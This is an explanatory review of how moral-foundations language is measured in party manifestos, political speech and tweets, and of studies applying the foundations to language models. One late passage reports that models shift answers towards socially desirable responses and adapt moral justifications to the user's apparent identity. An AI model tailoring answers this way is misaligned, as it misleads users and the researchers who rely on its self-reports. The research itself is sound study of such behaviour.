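DDR's average scores can't be compared with those of the other tools because the scores are in different units. An MFD score of 0.05 means that 5% of the words are on the list, while a DDR score of 0.43 is a cosine similarity, and even a text with no moral content has some similarity with "fairness". Stecker and Hopp infer from the averages that DDR shows much more moral language in manifestos than the other tools do, but the averages don't measure how moral the manifestos are.

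The last column is more informative. A manifesto that DDR scores high for Care nearly always scores high for Purity and Betrayal too, so DDR seems to measure one broad quality of the text, perhaps how abstract or emotional its vocabulary is. The negative correlations in the eMFD may also come from its method. It separates virtue from vice by the sentiment of the words, so a cheerful manifesto will tend to score high on every virtue and low on every vice. Stecker and Hopp recommend the eMFD and CCR to researchers who want to tell virtue from vice, but the eMFD's clean separation doesn't help with that if it only reflects tone.

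### The same manifesto in two languages

For the three instruments that had translated versions, Stecker and Hopp then scored each manifesto twice, once in English with the English version and once in its original language with the translated version. For CCR, the two sets of scores mostly correlated at around 0.6, with the lowest correlations for violations of Loyalty and Purity. For the MFD, the correlations ranged from 0 to a little above 0.5, and the German word lists did especially badly on Authority and Purity.

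The paper is inconsistent about DDR. In the results section, most of DDR's correlations are above 0.6, about as high as CCR's, but according to the discussion, DDR had the lowest agreement across languages and is not a reliable choice. The reported correlations support the first description, but they don't show that DDR measures the foundations well, because a score that reflects general vocabulary could also stay similar after translation.

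### When the choice of tool reverses the result

To test whether tools that disagree still lead to the same conclusions, Stecker and Hopp repeated a study by Linda Bos and Sophie Minihold, who had used the MFD to examine whether a party's ideology predicts the moral language of its manifesto. Experts had rated the parties on a scale from green, alternative and libertarian to traditional, authoritarian and nationalist. Ratings from within two years were available for only 92 manifestos. For each instrument and each pole, Stecker and Hopp ran a regression controlling for the year, the country and whether the party was in government.

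Ideology mostly made no difference to scores from the eMFD or DDR, but it predicted MFD scores for the positive poles of three foundations. More traditionalist parties used less Fairness language when measured with the MFD or MFD2, as Moral Foundations Theory predicts, but more when measured with CCR. A researcher could thus report support for the theory or evidence against it from the same 92 documents.

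The reason for the reversal is unknown. CCR may be picking up subject matter, since a manifesto with long passages on law and government could resemble the questionnaire's Fairness statement simply because both discuss lawmaking.

Results also changed with language. Traditionalist parties appeared to use more Care language in Dutch- and German-speaking countries and less in English-speaking ones when measured with the MFD. Real differences between countries or bad translations of the word list could explain some of this.

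Stecker and Hopp's regressions should also be read with some caution. Six instruments and ten poles allow up to 60 tests, of which about three would look significant by chance even if ideology had no effect. Stecker and Hopp also departed from the original study by scoring whole documents instead of sentences and leaving out a control for sentiment. None of this explains why the instruments disagree, since the same choices applied to all six.

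### What disagreement can prove

Stecker and Hopp call the reversed results errors of sign, but we can't tell which tool made the error without knowing the right answer. Their only human-coded benchmark was "Traditional Morality", a category already marked by coders at the Manifesto Project, the source of the texts. CCR matched it best by far, which counts in CCR's favour, but the category covers only part of what the foundations cover. A tool could match it well and still be useless for measuring Care. No one had labelled the manifestos for the five foundations, so the study cannot show which tool measures them best, or whether any tool measures them at all.

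Disagreement does set a limit on how good the tools can be. Suppose two tools' scores have correlations of r₁ and r₂ with the true amount of Loyalty in the texts, and no correlation with each other. Then:

r₁² + r₂² ≤ 1

If one tool is excellent, with r₁ = 0.9, the other can reach at most √(1 − 0.81) = 0.44. If they are equally good, neither can exceed 0.71. With five equally good tools, all uncorrelated with each other, the limit falls to 0.45. The rule applies only roughly here, because it is for ordinary correlations and Kendall's τ runs on a different scale. At most one of these instruments can therefore measure a foundation in manifestos very accurately, and the others must be mediocre or worse.

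The texts may have made the task unusually hard. Manifestos belong to one genre, and those studied here average nearly 1,200 sentences, so their average scores are similar and difficult to rank. The instruments would probably agree more on whether a sermon contains more Purity than a tax guide, but researchers who compare parties need to detect small differences.

These results bear on construct validity, the degree to which a score measures the concept it is named after. When several tools measure several concepts, psychologists' standard test is whether scores for the same concept from different tools correlate more strongly than scores for different concepts from the same tool. DDR fails this test badly. Its Care score correlates far more strongly with its own Purity score than with any other tool's Care score, which means the score depends more on the tool used than on the foundation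 it is supposed to measure.

Agreement between tools would not show what they measure either, because tools can share a mistake. The MFD and MFD2 correlate partly because both count words without their context. Stecker and Hopp suggest choosing the instruments that best predict outcomes such as persuasion, voting and sharing. Those instruments would be useful, but a score can predict an outcome without measuring the foundation it is named after. The eMFD's Purity score probably did this with Facebook shares. To establish what a score measures, researchers need labels from people who have read the texts.

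### The left and the right in surveys

Moral Foundations Theory is best known for its claim about politics, which is also the claim researchers have most often tested in text. In *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations*, Graham, Haidt and Nosek reported that liberals endorsed and used Care and Fairness more than the other three foundations, while conservatives used all five more equally.

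The claim is about how a person's moral concern is spread across the foundations, not how much they have in total. If a liberal rates Care and Fairness at 4 out of 5 and the other foundations at 2, and a conservative rates all of them at 3, both fit the theory, even though the conservative cares less about suffering than the liberal.

Surveys mostly find the differences between left and right that the theory predicts. *Liberals vs Conservatives*, a set of lecture notes on moral psychology, summarises a 2021 meta-analysis by Kivikangas and colleagues in which conservatives generally scored lower than liberals on Care and Fairness and higher on Loyalty, Authority and Purity. The pattern held across different forms of the questionnaire and methods of analysis. It also appeared among Dutch students, whether researchers asked them about their politics directly or used an indirect measure.

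But the size of the difference depends heavily on who answers. In the representative samples, which Kivikangas and colleagues think give the least biased estimates for the general population, every association between a foundation and political orientation was close to zero. The same was true of the Black respondents in those samples. In New Zealand, Care and Fairness were only weakly related to conservatism. Perhaps people who volunteer for surveys about morality and politics have more consistent views than most. It is safer to say that liberals and conservatives have different moral profiles among politically engaged people than in whole populations.

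It also matters what the survey asks. Blumenau and Lauderdale, in *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Very Similar Sets of Foundations*, suspected that people who rate abstract principles are partly describing their politics. They showed 2,375 Americans and 1,598 Britons pairs of concrete violations and asked which was worse. One pair set a man who lied about how many days he had taken off work against a man who left his dog out in the rain as a punishment. In a further experiment, 2,321 Americans compared pairs of items from the MFQ instead. For each set of items, the researchers estimated how the left and the right would rank them, and correlated the two rankings:

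| Groups compared | Concrete violations | Questionnaire items |
|---|---|---|
| Left and right, United States | 0.91 | 0.37 |
| Left and right, United Kingdom | 0.94 | Not tested |
| "Strongly liberal" and "strongly conservative", United States | 0.82 | 0.05 |

The left and the right did not differ at all on Purity when they judged concrete acts. The gap on Loyalty was about the same in both experiments. Conservatives who call loyalty and authority central to their morality still judged violations of them, on average, less bad than cruelty or cheating.

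The high correlations do not quite show that the two sides have the same moral intuitions. The 74 violations ranged from trivial to appalling, and any two groups will agree that the appalling ones are worse. That agreement can produce a correlation above 0.9 even if one group consistently judges disloyalty a little more harshly. The violations were also chosen to be apolitical, which probably removes the cases where the two sides differ most. Still, the large contrast between the columns suggests that a good part of the left-right difference on questionnaires lies in how people describe their morality.

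If so, the difference should be easier to find in text, because political writing is full of abstract principles and people use it to explain their morality to others.

### The left and the right in text

The first test in text was the study of sermons for which Graham, Haidt and Nosek created the MFD. Simple word counts showed that, as predicted, liberal clergy used more Care and Fairness words and conservative clergy used more Authority and Purity words. Contrary to prediction, liberal clergy also used more Loyalty words. Four correct predictions out of five is a respectable result, but liberal and conservative churches differ in theology as well as politics. A preacher who talks about sin and obedience to God will score high on Purity and Authority whatever the congregation's politics.

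Jeremy Frimer tested the finding more widely in 2020, with two replications and six extensions to other kinds of text. Only 30% of the original results replicated, and the effects were about 38 times smaller. At that scale, a difference of one standard deviation between liberals and conservatives would shrink to 0.03 standard deviations, too small for a reader to notice. In political texts such as party platforms and speeches in Congress, the results were inconsistent and depended on which dictionary he used.

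Other researchers have found larger differences, though seldom the full pattern. In *How Words Do the Work of Politics* (2013), Clifford and Jerit analysed 12 years of *New York Times* coverage of stem-cell research. Eyal Sagi and Morteza Dehghani studied Senate debates on abortion, and Joanna Sterling and John Jost studied tweets by citizens and members of Congress. Kobi Hackenburg and others used MFD2 to score 139,412 tweets from 39 presidential primary campaigns, according to PsyPost's *Fascinating study reveals how Trump's moral rhetoric diverges from common Republican language* (2024). Kraft and Klemmensen counted moral words in 349 major speeches by American and British politicians, some dating back to the 1930s.

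| Texts | What fits the theory | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| Articles on stem-cell research, 1999–2010 | Supporters of the research used more Care language, and only opponents used Purity language | Purity language was rare |
| Senate abortion debates, 1989–2006 | Republicans used more Purity language | Reports of the Fairness result conflict |
| 11 million tweets by US residents | Liberals expressed more Fairness; conservatives more Loyalty, Authority and Purity | Among the most politically sophisticated, conservatives used more Care language |
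| Tweets by members of Congress, 2014 | Liberals used more Care and Fairness words; conservatives more Authority words | Liberals used more Loyalty and Purity words |
| Presidential primary campaigns | Democrats stressed care and just treatment; Republicans stressed loyalty and hierarchy | Donald Trump's language differed from that of other Republicans |
| Major speeches, United States and United Kingdom | Little | Both sides used much the same moral words; Democratic presidents used slightly more Loyalty words |

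Two summaries of the same paper disagree about the Senate debates, which shows that second-hand summaries can be unreliable. Kraft and Klemmensen write that Democrats relied more on Fairness, while Wang and Inbar (2020), in *Moral-Language Use by U.S. Political Elites*, write that Republicans did.

Citizens' words fit the theory better than politicians' do. The tweets by residents are one example. Another comes from Kraft (2018), which examined open-ended answers in a large survey about the 2012 US election, where people explained their political views without being asked about morality. Liberals and conservatives differed systematically in the moral words they used. People whose news sources contained more moral language also relied more on moral considerations in their answers, so some of this vocabulary may have come from the media.

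### Moral language and political power

Wang and Inbar asked whether moral language depends on who is in power. They used DDR to score 687,360 tweets posted from 578 accounts of members of Congress between January 2016 and January 2018. Democrats scored 0.19 to 0.39 standard deviations higher than Republicans on all ten poles, including those for Loyalty, Authority and Purity. Both parties used more moral language after Trump won the presidency in November 2016, but the increase was larger among Democrats for nine of the ten poles.

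The 2017 data alone would suggest that Democrats use more moral language in general. Wang and Inbar tested this by scoring 2,630,688 speeches in Congress from 1981 to 2017, during which control of each chamber changed hands several times. Democrats used more language about the positive poles of Care and Fairness, by 0.15 and 0.17 standard deviations, and the parties did not differ significantly on the other eight poles. The party in the minority in its chamber used more moral language on seven of the ten poles, and this was equally true of Democrats and Republicans.

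The main exception was the positive pole of Authority, which the majority party talked about more in both chambers. This makes sense, because calls for respect and obedience are more useful to those in charge. To explain the rest of the pattern, Wang and Inbar suggest that a group under threat defends its identity by treating its values as sacred, and that a party out of power needs to mobilize supporters, which moral language does well. Control of the presidency had only small effects in the speeches, so it cannot easily explain the jump in moral language in Democratic tweets after 2016. Trump may have been a special case, or politicians may react differently on Twitter than in a debating chamber.

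These results depend on DDR, which barely separated the foundations in party manifestos. If it did no better on tweets, Democrats' higher scores on all ten poles would be close to a single finding rather than ten. Wang and Inbar compared DDR with human ratings of some tweets and speeches and report good agreement, with average F1 scores of 0.87 and 0.79. When the method's developers validated it earlier on tweets, the average was only 0.50, still much better than the 0.28 for word counts. The selection of tweets for the human raters may explain the difference.

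The tweets also show a hint of the predicted pattern. The gap between the parties was widest for violations of Fairness and narrowest for the positive pole of Loyalty. The theory is about the balance between foundations, so a party that uses more moral language of every kind can still lean towards Fairness as predicted.

### Why speech may differ from conviction

Politicians adapt their words to their audience. Benjamin Enke compared survey answers from more than 200,000 Americans with the language of their representatives and found that members of Congress use the moral language their own constituents prefer. He also found that differences in moral language between presidential candidates tend to fade after the primaries, when candidates turn from their own side to the whole electorate. This difference in audience could explain why primary campaigns showed the predicted pattern while addresses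 to the nation did not.

Kraft and Klemmensen expected the same contrast between speeches to party conferences and speeches to the whole country, but did not find it in word counts. In televised presidential debates, Democrats even used more Loyalty and Authority words than Republicans, contrary to the theory. Kraft and Klemmensen suggest that Democratic candidates may have been trying to win conservative voters or unite a more varied coalition. Both explanations are plausible, and under either one a politician could score high on Loyalty without caring much about it.

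The topic matters as well. In this invented example, politicians from both parties use 6 Care words per 1,000 when they discuss health and 1 per 1,000 when they discuss taxes:

| | Share of speech about health | Share about taxes | Care words per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First party | 80% | 20% | 5.0 |
| Second party | 20% | 80% | 2.0 |

The first party appears to care two and a half times as much as the second, although both speak identically on each subject. An analyst can compare the parties within each topic, but this may remove a real difference between them, since a party might talk about health because it cares about suffering.

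Left and right can also mean different things by the same moral word. Haidt writes about this for fairness, rights and liberty on the blog The Righteous Mind. Kraft and Klemmensen also found such differences when they removed the moral word from each sentence and compared the remaining words. In the United States, sentences with Loyalty words were more alike within a party than between the parties, though the evidence was weak. In Britain, the parties differed most clearly in sentences with Fairness words.

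Kraft and Klemmensen give an example from the 2016 debates. Hillary Clinton said that the wealthy should pay their fair share of tax, and Trump said the same about NATO countries and defence. The method treats these as very different sentences, but the two candidates seem to share the idea that those who benefit should contribute, and to disagree about who is failing to pay. Kraft and Klemmensen acknowledge that the method partly measures what a sentence is about. It therefore overstates how far the parties differ over the meaning of fairness.

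### Whether moral concerns shape ideology or follow from it

Moral Foundations Theory suggests that intuitions come first and draw people towards the left or the right. Peter Hatemi, Charles Crabtree and Kevin Smith challenged this in 2019, using surveys that the same people answered more than once. People's ideology predicted how their moral answers would change between surveys, but their moral answers did not predict changes in their ideology, which suggests that people adjust their stated principles to fit their politics.

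Supporters of the theory can reasonably reply that MFQ scores are noisy, which makes them poor predictors of anything, including ideology. Even if the influence ran equally in both directions, the more stable measure would look like the cause. Moral intuitions might also have shaped ideology in childhood or adolescence, before the surveys began. But measurement noise does not explain why ideology predicted the moral answers, so ideology probably has at least some influence on them.

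The result is also less damaging to the theory's intuitionism than it seems. The MFQ asks people to reflect on their principles, and according to Haidt's social intuitionist model, such reflections are mostly justifications that people produce after making an intuitive judgment. If so, the answers should follow a person's commitments. But much of the evidence for moral differences between left and right comes from the same questionnaire. Supporters cannot dismiss the answers that do not fit the theory as rationalizations and still treat the rest as evidence of intuition.

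Smith and others raised a related objection in 2017. They found that the moral foundations are less heritable than political ideology, meaning that genetic differences account for a smaller share of the differences between people. People's answers about the foundations also changed considerably over time. If the foundations were the deep, stable source of ideology, one would expect them to be more heritable than ideology and people's answers to change little.

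Low heritability does not count against the claim that the foundations are innate. Genes give nearly everybody ten fingers at birth, but most variation in the number of fingers comes from accidents, so its heritability is low. A readiness that all humans share could likewise have low heritability, and noise lowers the estimate further. The finding does weaken the political claim, which requires lasting differences between individuals that precede their ideology.

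Hatemi and colleagues accept that moral concerns and ideology are correlated and dispute only which causes which. A high Authority score in a conservative's writing may therefore reflect what conservatives have learned to say.

### Moral reframing

If the left and right respond to different foundations, a campaigner might win over opponents by presenting a policy in their moral terms, a technique called moral reframing. Haidt and Joseph gave an early example when they advised defending gay marriage in terms of order and stability. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer later reported experiments in which the technique helped to persuade people.

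Martin Day and others (2014) tested whether moral language that suits the audience strengthens opinions they already hold, and whether it moves them towards the other side. In both of their studies, it strengthened existing opinions. The evidence for persuasion was weaker. In one study, conservatives became somewhat more favourable to liberal positions when the message used foundations that matter to conservatives, but there was no matching effect on liberals.

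Reframing may also put off the campaigner's own side. PsyPost's *Liberals hesitate to share progressive causes framed with conservative moral language* describes experiments in which liberals were less willing to support a progressive cause when the message appealed to binding foundations such as Loyalty. They were slightly more reluctant when they would have to share the message publicly, which suggests they were partly thinking about what it would signal about them. Conservatives were equally willing to support a message about border control in either moral language.

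The researchers suggest that conservatives may find both kinds of language consistent with their views, which would fit the claim that they draw on all five foundations. A simpler explanation is that conservatives already supported border control so strongly that the wording could do little to change their support. A message about an issue on which conservatives were undecided would be a better test.

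## Applying the foundations to language models themselves

Besides having language models label other people's text, researchers use the foundations to describe the models themselves, partly because people now ask chatbots for moral advice. A model's questionnaire answers can differ from its writing, as a person's can, and it is unclear whether a model has convictions.

| What researchers measure | What it could show | What it assumes |
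|---|---|---|
| Answers to the MFQ or to vignettes | Which violations a model rates as worse, and how models differ | The ratings predict how the model responds in other situations |
| Moral content of the text a model writes | Which foundations users meet in its advice and explanations | The scoring tool is accurate, and the wording reflects more than the topic |
| Patterns in a model's internal activity | Whether the model distinguishes one foundation from another | A pattern found with test sentences also tracks the foundation in other text |

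### Answers to questionnaires and vignettes

In an early study, Abdulhai and colleagues (2023) gave the MFQ to GPT-3 and PaLM. Others have since used the Moral Foundations Vignettes. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, had 21 models from six companies rate 116 vignettes from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). The study compared their ratings with those of the Americans whom the vignettes' developers had surveyed.

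On average, the models rated violations of Care, Fairness and Liberty more severely than the Americans did, and violations of Loyalty, Authority and Purity less severely. The gap was widest for Loyalty. For nearly every company, the larger and more capable models were further from the human ratings.

Kirgis describes this as a liberal slant. But Blumenau and Lauderdale found no difference between the American left and right on Purity when people judged concrete acts, so a low rating for a Purity vignette is weak evidence of political leaning. Kirgis suggests the Loyalty gap could also arise because loyalty often conflicts with honesty, and companies train their models to be honest. In one vignette, an employee is disloyal because he jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year, but what he says may well be true.

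*Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, a 2026 conference paper by Oliver, Crawley and colleagues, covers GPT-4, Claude, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 3, Mistral and DeepSeek V-3. The researchers gave each chatbot 90 vignettes five times, in a different order each time. Fairness violations got the highest average rating (2.86) and Loyalty violations the lowest (1.50). All six chatbots rated violations of the individualizing foundations as worse than violations of the binding ones. The gap ranged from 0.53 points for Grok 3 to 0.93 for Claude.

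Oliver and colleagues conclude that the models give more weight to Care and Fairness. However, their study had no human comparison group, and Kirgis found that people rating these vignettes rank the foundations in roughly the same order. Part of the gap therefore probably arises because some vignettes describe worse offences than others. For example, copying a classmate's exam answers is worse than joking about one's employer.

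A different task can also produce a different ranking. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, asked ten newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which of two people was morally better when each was described by a single act. They converted the choices into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Authority acts had the highest average rating in eight of the ten models, and Purity acts had the lowest in all ten.

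The differences are small, though. Averaged over the models, Authority acts scored 1019 and Purity acts 972. Under the usual Elo formula, the chance that an act rated 1019 beats one rated 972 is:

1 / (1 + 10^((972 − 1019) / 400)) = 0.57

The acts include virtues as well as wrongs, so a foundation represented by more heroic acts will get a higher average. The ranking may therefore reflect the choice of acts more than any priority the models give to Authority.

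### The moral content of what models write

Most users read a model's prose and never see it fill in a rating scale. Zangari and colleagues describe an early comparison by Carrasco-Farre, who found that persuasive arguments written by Claude 3 Opus contained more moral-foundation words, both positive and negative, than arguments written by people.

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) tests whether a model's moral vocabulary depends on the question. The researchers gave six models 1,296 prompts about someone who witnesses a crime. The culprit was a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative, and the crimes ranged from minor to critical. Each prompt asked one of three questions: is it right to report the crime, do people report it, or do you report it? The researchers then counted the moral words in each model's explanation.

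The models nearly always favoured reporting when asked what is right. When asked what people do, they predicted much less reporting, especially of friends and relatives, and used more Loyalty words. Their answers about what they would do themselves were closer to what they said was right. In one case, the burglar was the witness's best friend. o3-mini mentioned theft and justice when explaining why reporting is right, and loyalty and betrayal when explaining why people might stay silent.

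The Loyalty words in such a prediction describe how other people feel and do not show that the model endorses loyalty. The topic also affects the word counts, because the dictionary counts "theft" towards Fairness and a model can hardly discuss a burglary without such words. The explanations contained only about five moral words each, so one word could change a foundation's share by 20 percentage points.

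Oliver and colleagues also asked their chatbots to justify every rating in one sentence, and checked whether each justification expressed the foundation that the vignette was designed to violate. The eMFD assigned the intended foundation to 57% of the justifications. The researchers' final method reached 88%, but it kept a keyword-based label whenever that label matched the intended foundation, so it used some of the answers it was supposed to predict. The 57% figure is fairer but hard to interpret, because a mismatch could mean that the chatbot gave an unexpected reason or that the dictionary mislabelled an ordinary one.

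### Locating a foundation inside a model

As a language model processes a sentence, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, which researchers call its activity or activations. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* uses these numbers to find a direction for each foundation, much as other researchers draw an axis between word vectors. It covers seven base models, which have only learned to predict text, and the versions of the same seven that their developers then trained to follow instructions. The method has four steps:

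1. Collect about 200 short scenarios for each foundation, plus a set in which somebody merely breaks a social convention.
2. Record the model's activity at the end of each scenario.
3. Average the activity for one foundation, such as Care, and subtract the average for a comparison set. The difference, scaled to a length of 1, is the Care direction.
4. Measure how far the activity for a new text lies along that direction.

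Suppose a layer's activity is only three numbers, which average (3, 5, 1) for Care scenarios and (3, 1, 4) for breaches of convention. The difference is (0, 4, −3). Dividing it by its length, 5, gives the Care direction, (0, 0.8, −0.6). A comment with activity (2, 4, 2) scores 0.8 × 4 − 0.6 × 2 = 2, and one with activity (2, 1, 3) scores −1.

The researchers tested the directions on hand-labelled Reddit comments. All five foundations were distinguishable in all seven base models, so the models had learned the distinctions before any instruction training. The separation was sometimes slight, with the paper giving a lower limit of 0.55 for the AUC, where guessing gives 0.5. The paper also uses the layer with the best separation in each case, which inflates the AUC.

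To test whether a direction affects what a model does, the researchers added it to the model's activity while the model answered the MFQ-2, a technique called steering. In the example, adding 5 units of the Care direction changes (2, 1, 3) to (2, 5, 0) and raises the Care score from −1 to 4. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the questionnaire score for the foundation rose almost linearly with the amount added and fell when the researchers subtracted the direction. Steering also shifted answers about political ideology and general values in the ways that moral psychology predicts.

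This is good evidence that the directions influence the models' answers rather than just correlating with them. But the answers were questionnaire ratings, so they don't show whether a model steered towards Care would also give more caring advice.

Changing one foundation without affecting the others can be difficult. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* reports results from a simpler method, which took each direction from a single pair of sentences and always used the same layer. Steering the model Gemma 4 towards Loyalty raised its Loyalty score by 5.7 points, but it also raised Purity by 5.9 and Authority by 8.4. Two Qwen models ended up with almost identical scores for all five foundations. Averaging over hundreds of scenarios probably removes many of the accidental features of a single pair.

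Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained a separate classifier on the activity of small base models for each of six foundations, including Liberty. The resulting directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts. This is evidence that the models represent the foundations as distinct but related, although the shared part could be emotional tone rather than morality. The directions did not divide into individualizing and binding groups, but the test was too weak to rule out such a division. There are only ten ways to split six foundations into two groups of three, so even a perfect match could not have reached the usual level of statistical significance.

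*Tracing Moral Foundations* treats the separate directions as support for moral pluralism over Gray and Schein's theory that all moral judgement concerns harm. That conclusion goes too far, because the models learned from text in which people use different words for cruelty and betrayal. A model needs to distinguish the two to predict those words, even if every human judgement about them begins with a sense of harm.

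### Whether a human questionnaire applies to a model

Critics object to the use of human questionnaires on models because psychologists validated them on people. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A questionnaire score describes a respondent only if fairly stable attitudes produce the answers.
2. Researchers can show which items belong together only if they have a suitable sample of respondents who differ from one another.
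3. The answers reveal attitudes only if respondents report them honestly.
4. None of these conditions can be taken for granted in a language model, so a model's score may not measure what the same score measures in a person.

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models the MFQ and two questionnaires about prejudice. Rewording the items changed most models' answers no more than it changed people's. But reversing the order of the response options changed many of the models' answers, even though it has little effect on people and doesn't alter the meaning of the question.

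The Norwegian experiments support the same conclusion. A short instruction to answer as a typical Norwegian survey respondent reduced three models' squared distance from the Norwegian average by 44% to 77%. The researchers call this instruction neutral, but it specifies a moderate moral outlook typical of Norwegians, which is a fairly strong hint. Three other models failed a check for inattentive answering, even though their average scores looked close to human ones.

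Two other findings are less decisive, because people behave similarly. In 2024, Nunes and colleagues reported "moral hypocrisy" in GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, a gap between the principles the models endorsed on the MFQ and their judgements of concrete vignettes. But Blumenau and Lauderdale found a similar gap among conservatives on loyalty. Simmons reported in 2022 that models adapt their moral justifications to the apparent identity of the person writing the prompt. Politicians also adapt theirs to their audience. Because models adapt in this way, one set of answers is a poor guide to the answers other users will get, whether or not the model has attitudes of its own.

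Jung and colleagues point out that nobody has established what a sample of models should be. It could consist of different models or of one model playing many characters, in which case the results may depend on which characters the researcher invents. Models may also vary in fewer ways than people do. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), a single dimension accounted for 47.1% of the variation between 50 models on 45 human questionnaires. Zhang and colleagues' 25 human participants were divided on five comparisons, but all ten models agreed on which person to favour in each.

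Kirgis looked for the structure of the foundations in the models' ratings. Loyalty, Authority and Purity were closely related, as the theory predicts, but Care was more closely related to Authority and Purity than to Fairness. Neither result is secure, because the study covered only 21 models, many of them from the same few companies.

Many questionnaires include reversed items, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet", so that a person who agrees with one should disagree with the other. *GYROval* (2026) describes a study in which Meyer and colleagues tested 56 models on 29 questionnaires. Scores on the two kinds of item were negatively correlated in people (−0.69 to −0.82) but positively correlated in models (0.61 to 0.81), so models that tended to agree with a statement also tended to agree with its opposite. Response habits of this kind accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation in the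 models' answers, compared with 9% to 16% in people's.

Models also tend to give answers that make them look good. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites a finding by Salecha and colleagues that models' answers moved towards the socially desirable end by up to 1.2 standard deviations as the models saw more items. The effect was stronger in more capable models.

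The most direct way to test a model's MFQ scores is to check whether they predict anything else. Jung and colleagues asked their models for advice on moral dilemmas, such as whether to report a colleague's poor performance, and had GPT-4o judge how far the advice supported each foundation. The correlations between MFQ scores and advice were weakly positive or negative. With only 16 models left in this comparison, a correlation had to reach about 0.5 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a modest link. Even so, it provides no support for using MFQ scores to predict a model's advice.

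### What stable differences can show

One reply is that consistent differences between models are informative whatever produces them. If one model reliably rates betrayal as less wrong than another does, their behaviour differs even if neither model has any attitude to betrayal.

*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (Shao, Tao and colleagues, 2026) provides the best support for this reply, showing that the models it tested have distinctive and repeatable ways of answering. In April 2026, the researchers gave nine models seven questionnaires, including the MFQ, five times each in Chinese and English. A classifier given only the answers identified the model about 82% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Its accuracy was still up to 78% when it was trained on answers in one language and tested on the other.

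But a model's answers can be distinctive without reflecting moral differences. The pattern of unanswered items alone identified the model 67% to 78% of the time. On the MFQ, about 15% of items had no valid answer after five attempts, compared with 27% of Loyalty items. Some of these gaps are reasonable, since a model has no country whose history it could be proud of.

The scores also depend on how researchers ask the questions. Of the seven questionnaires, the MFQ was the most sensitive to a change in instructions, but researchers ran the two versions two months apart, and the companies may have updated their models in between. Switching from English to Chinese generally raised scores for Purity, Loyalty and Authority and lowered them for Fairness. A claim that a model "values Fairness most" is therefore incomplete without the language and prompt used.

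The reply justifies comparing models under the same conditions, but it does not justify using a questionnaire to predict how a model will advise its users. To study that, researchers need to collect the advice itself, varying the wording and the user's apparent identity, and have people label it. Clausen and colleagues similarly recommend testing how consistent and certain a model's moral judgements are, which does not require deciding which judgements are correct.

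Any general conclusion should also state how recent the tested models were. The newest models in these studies, such as GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, are from the first half of 2026, and companies have since released more capable ones. Kirgis found that models move away from human ratings as they become more capable, but that finding is based on models from 2025 and earlier. Shao and colleagues tested newer models but compared them with people only on a personality questionnaire, so their results do not show whether the trend has continued.
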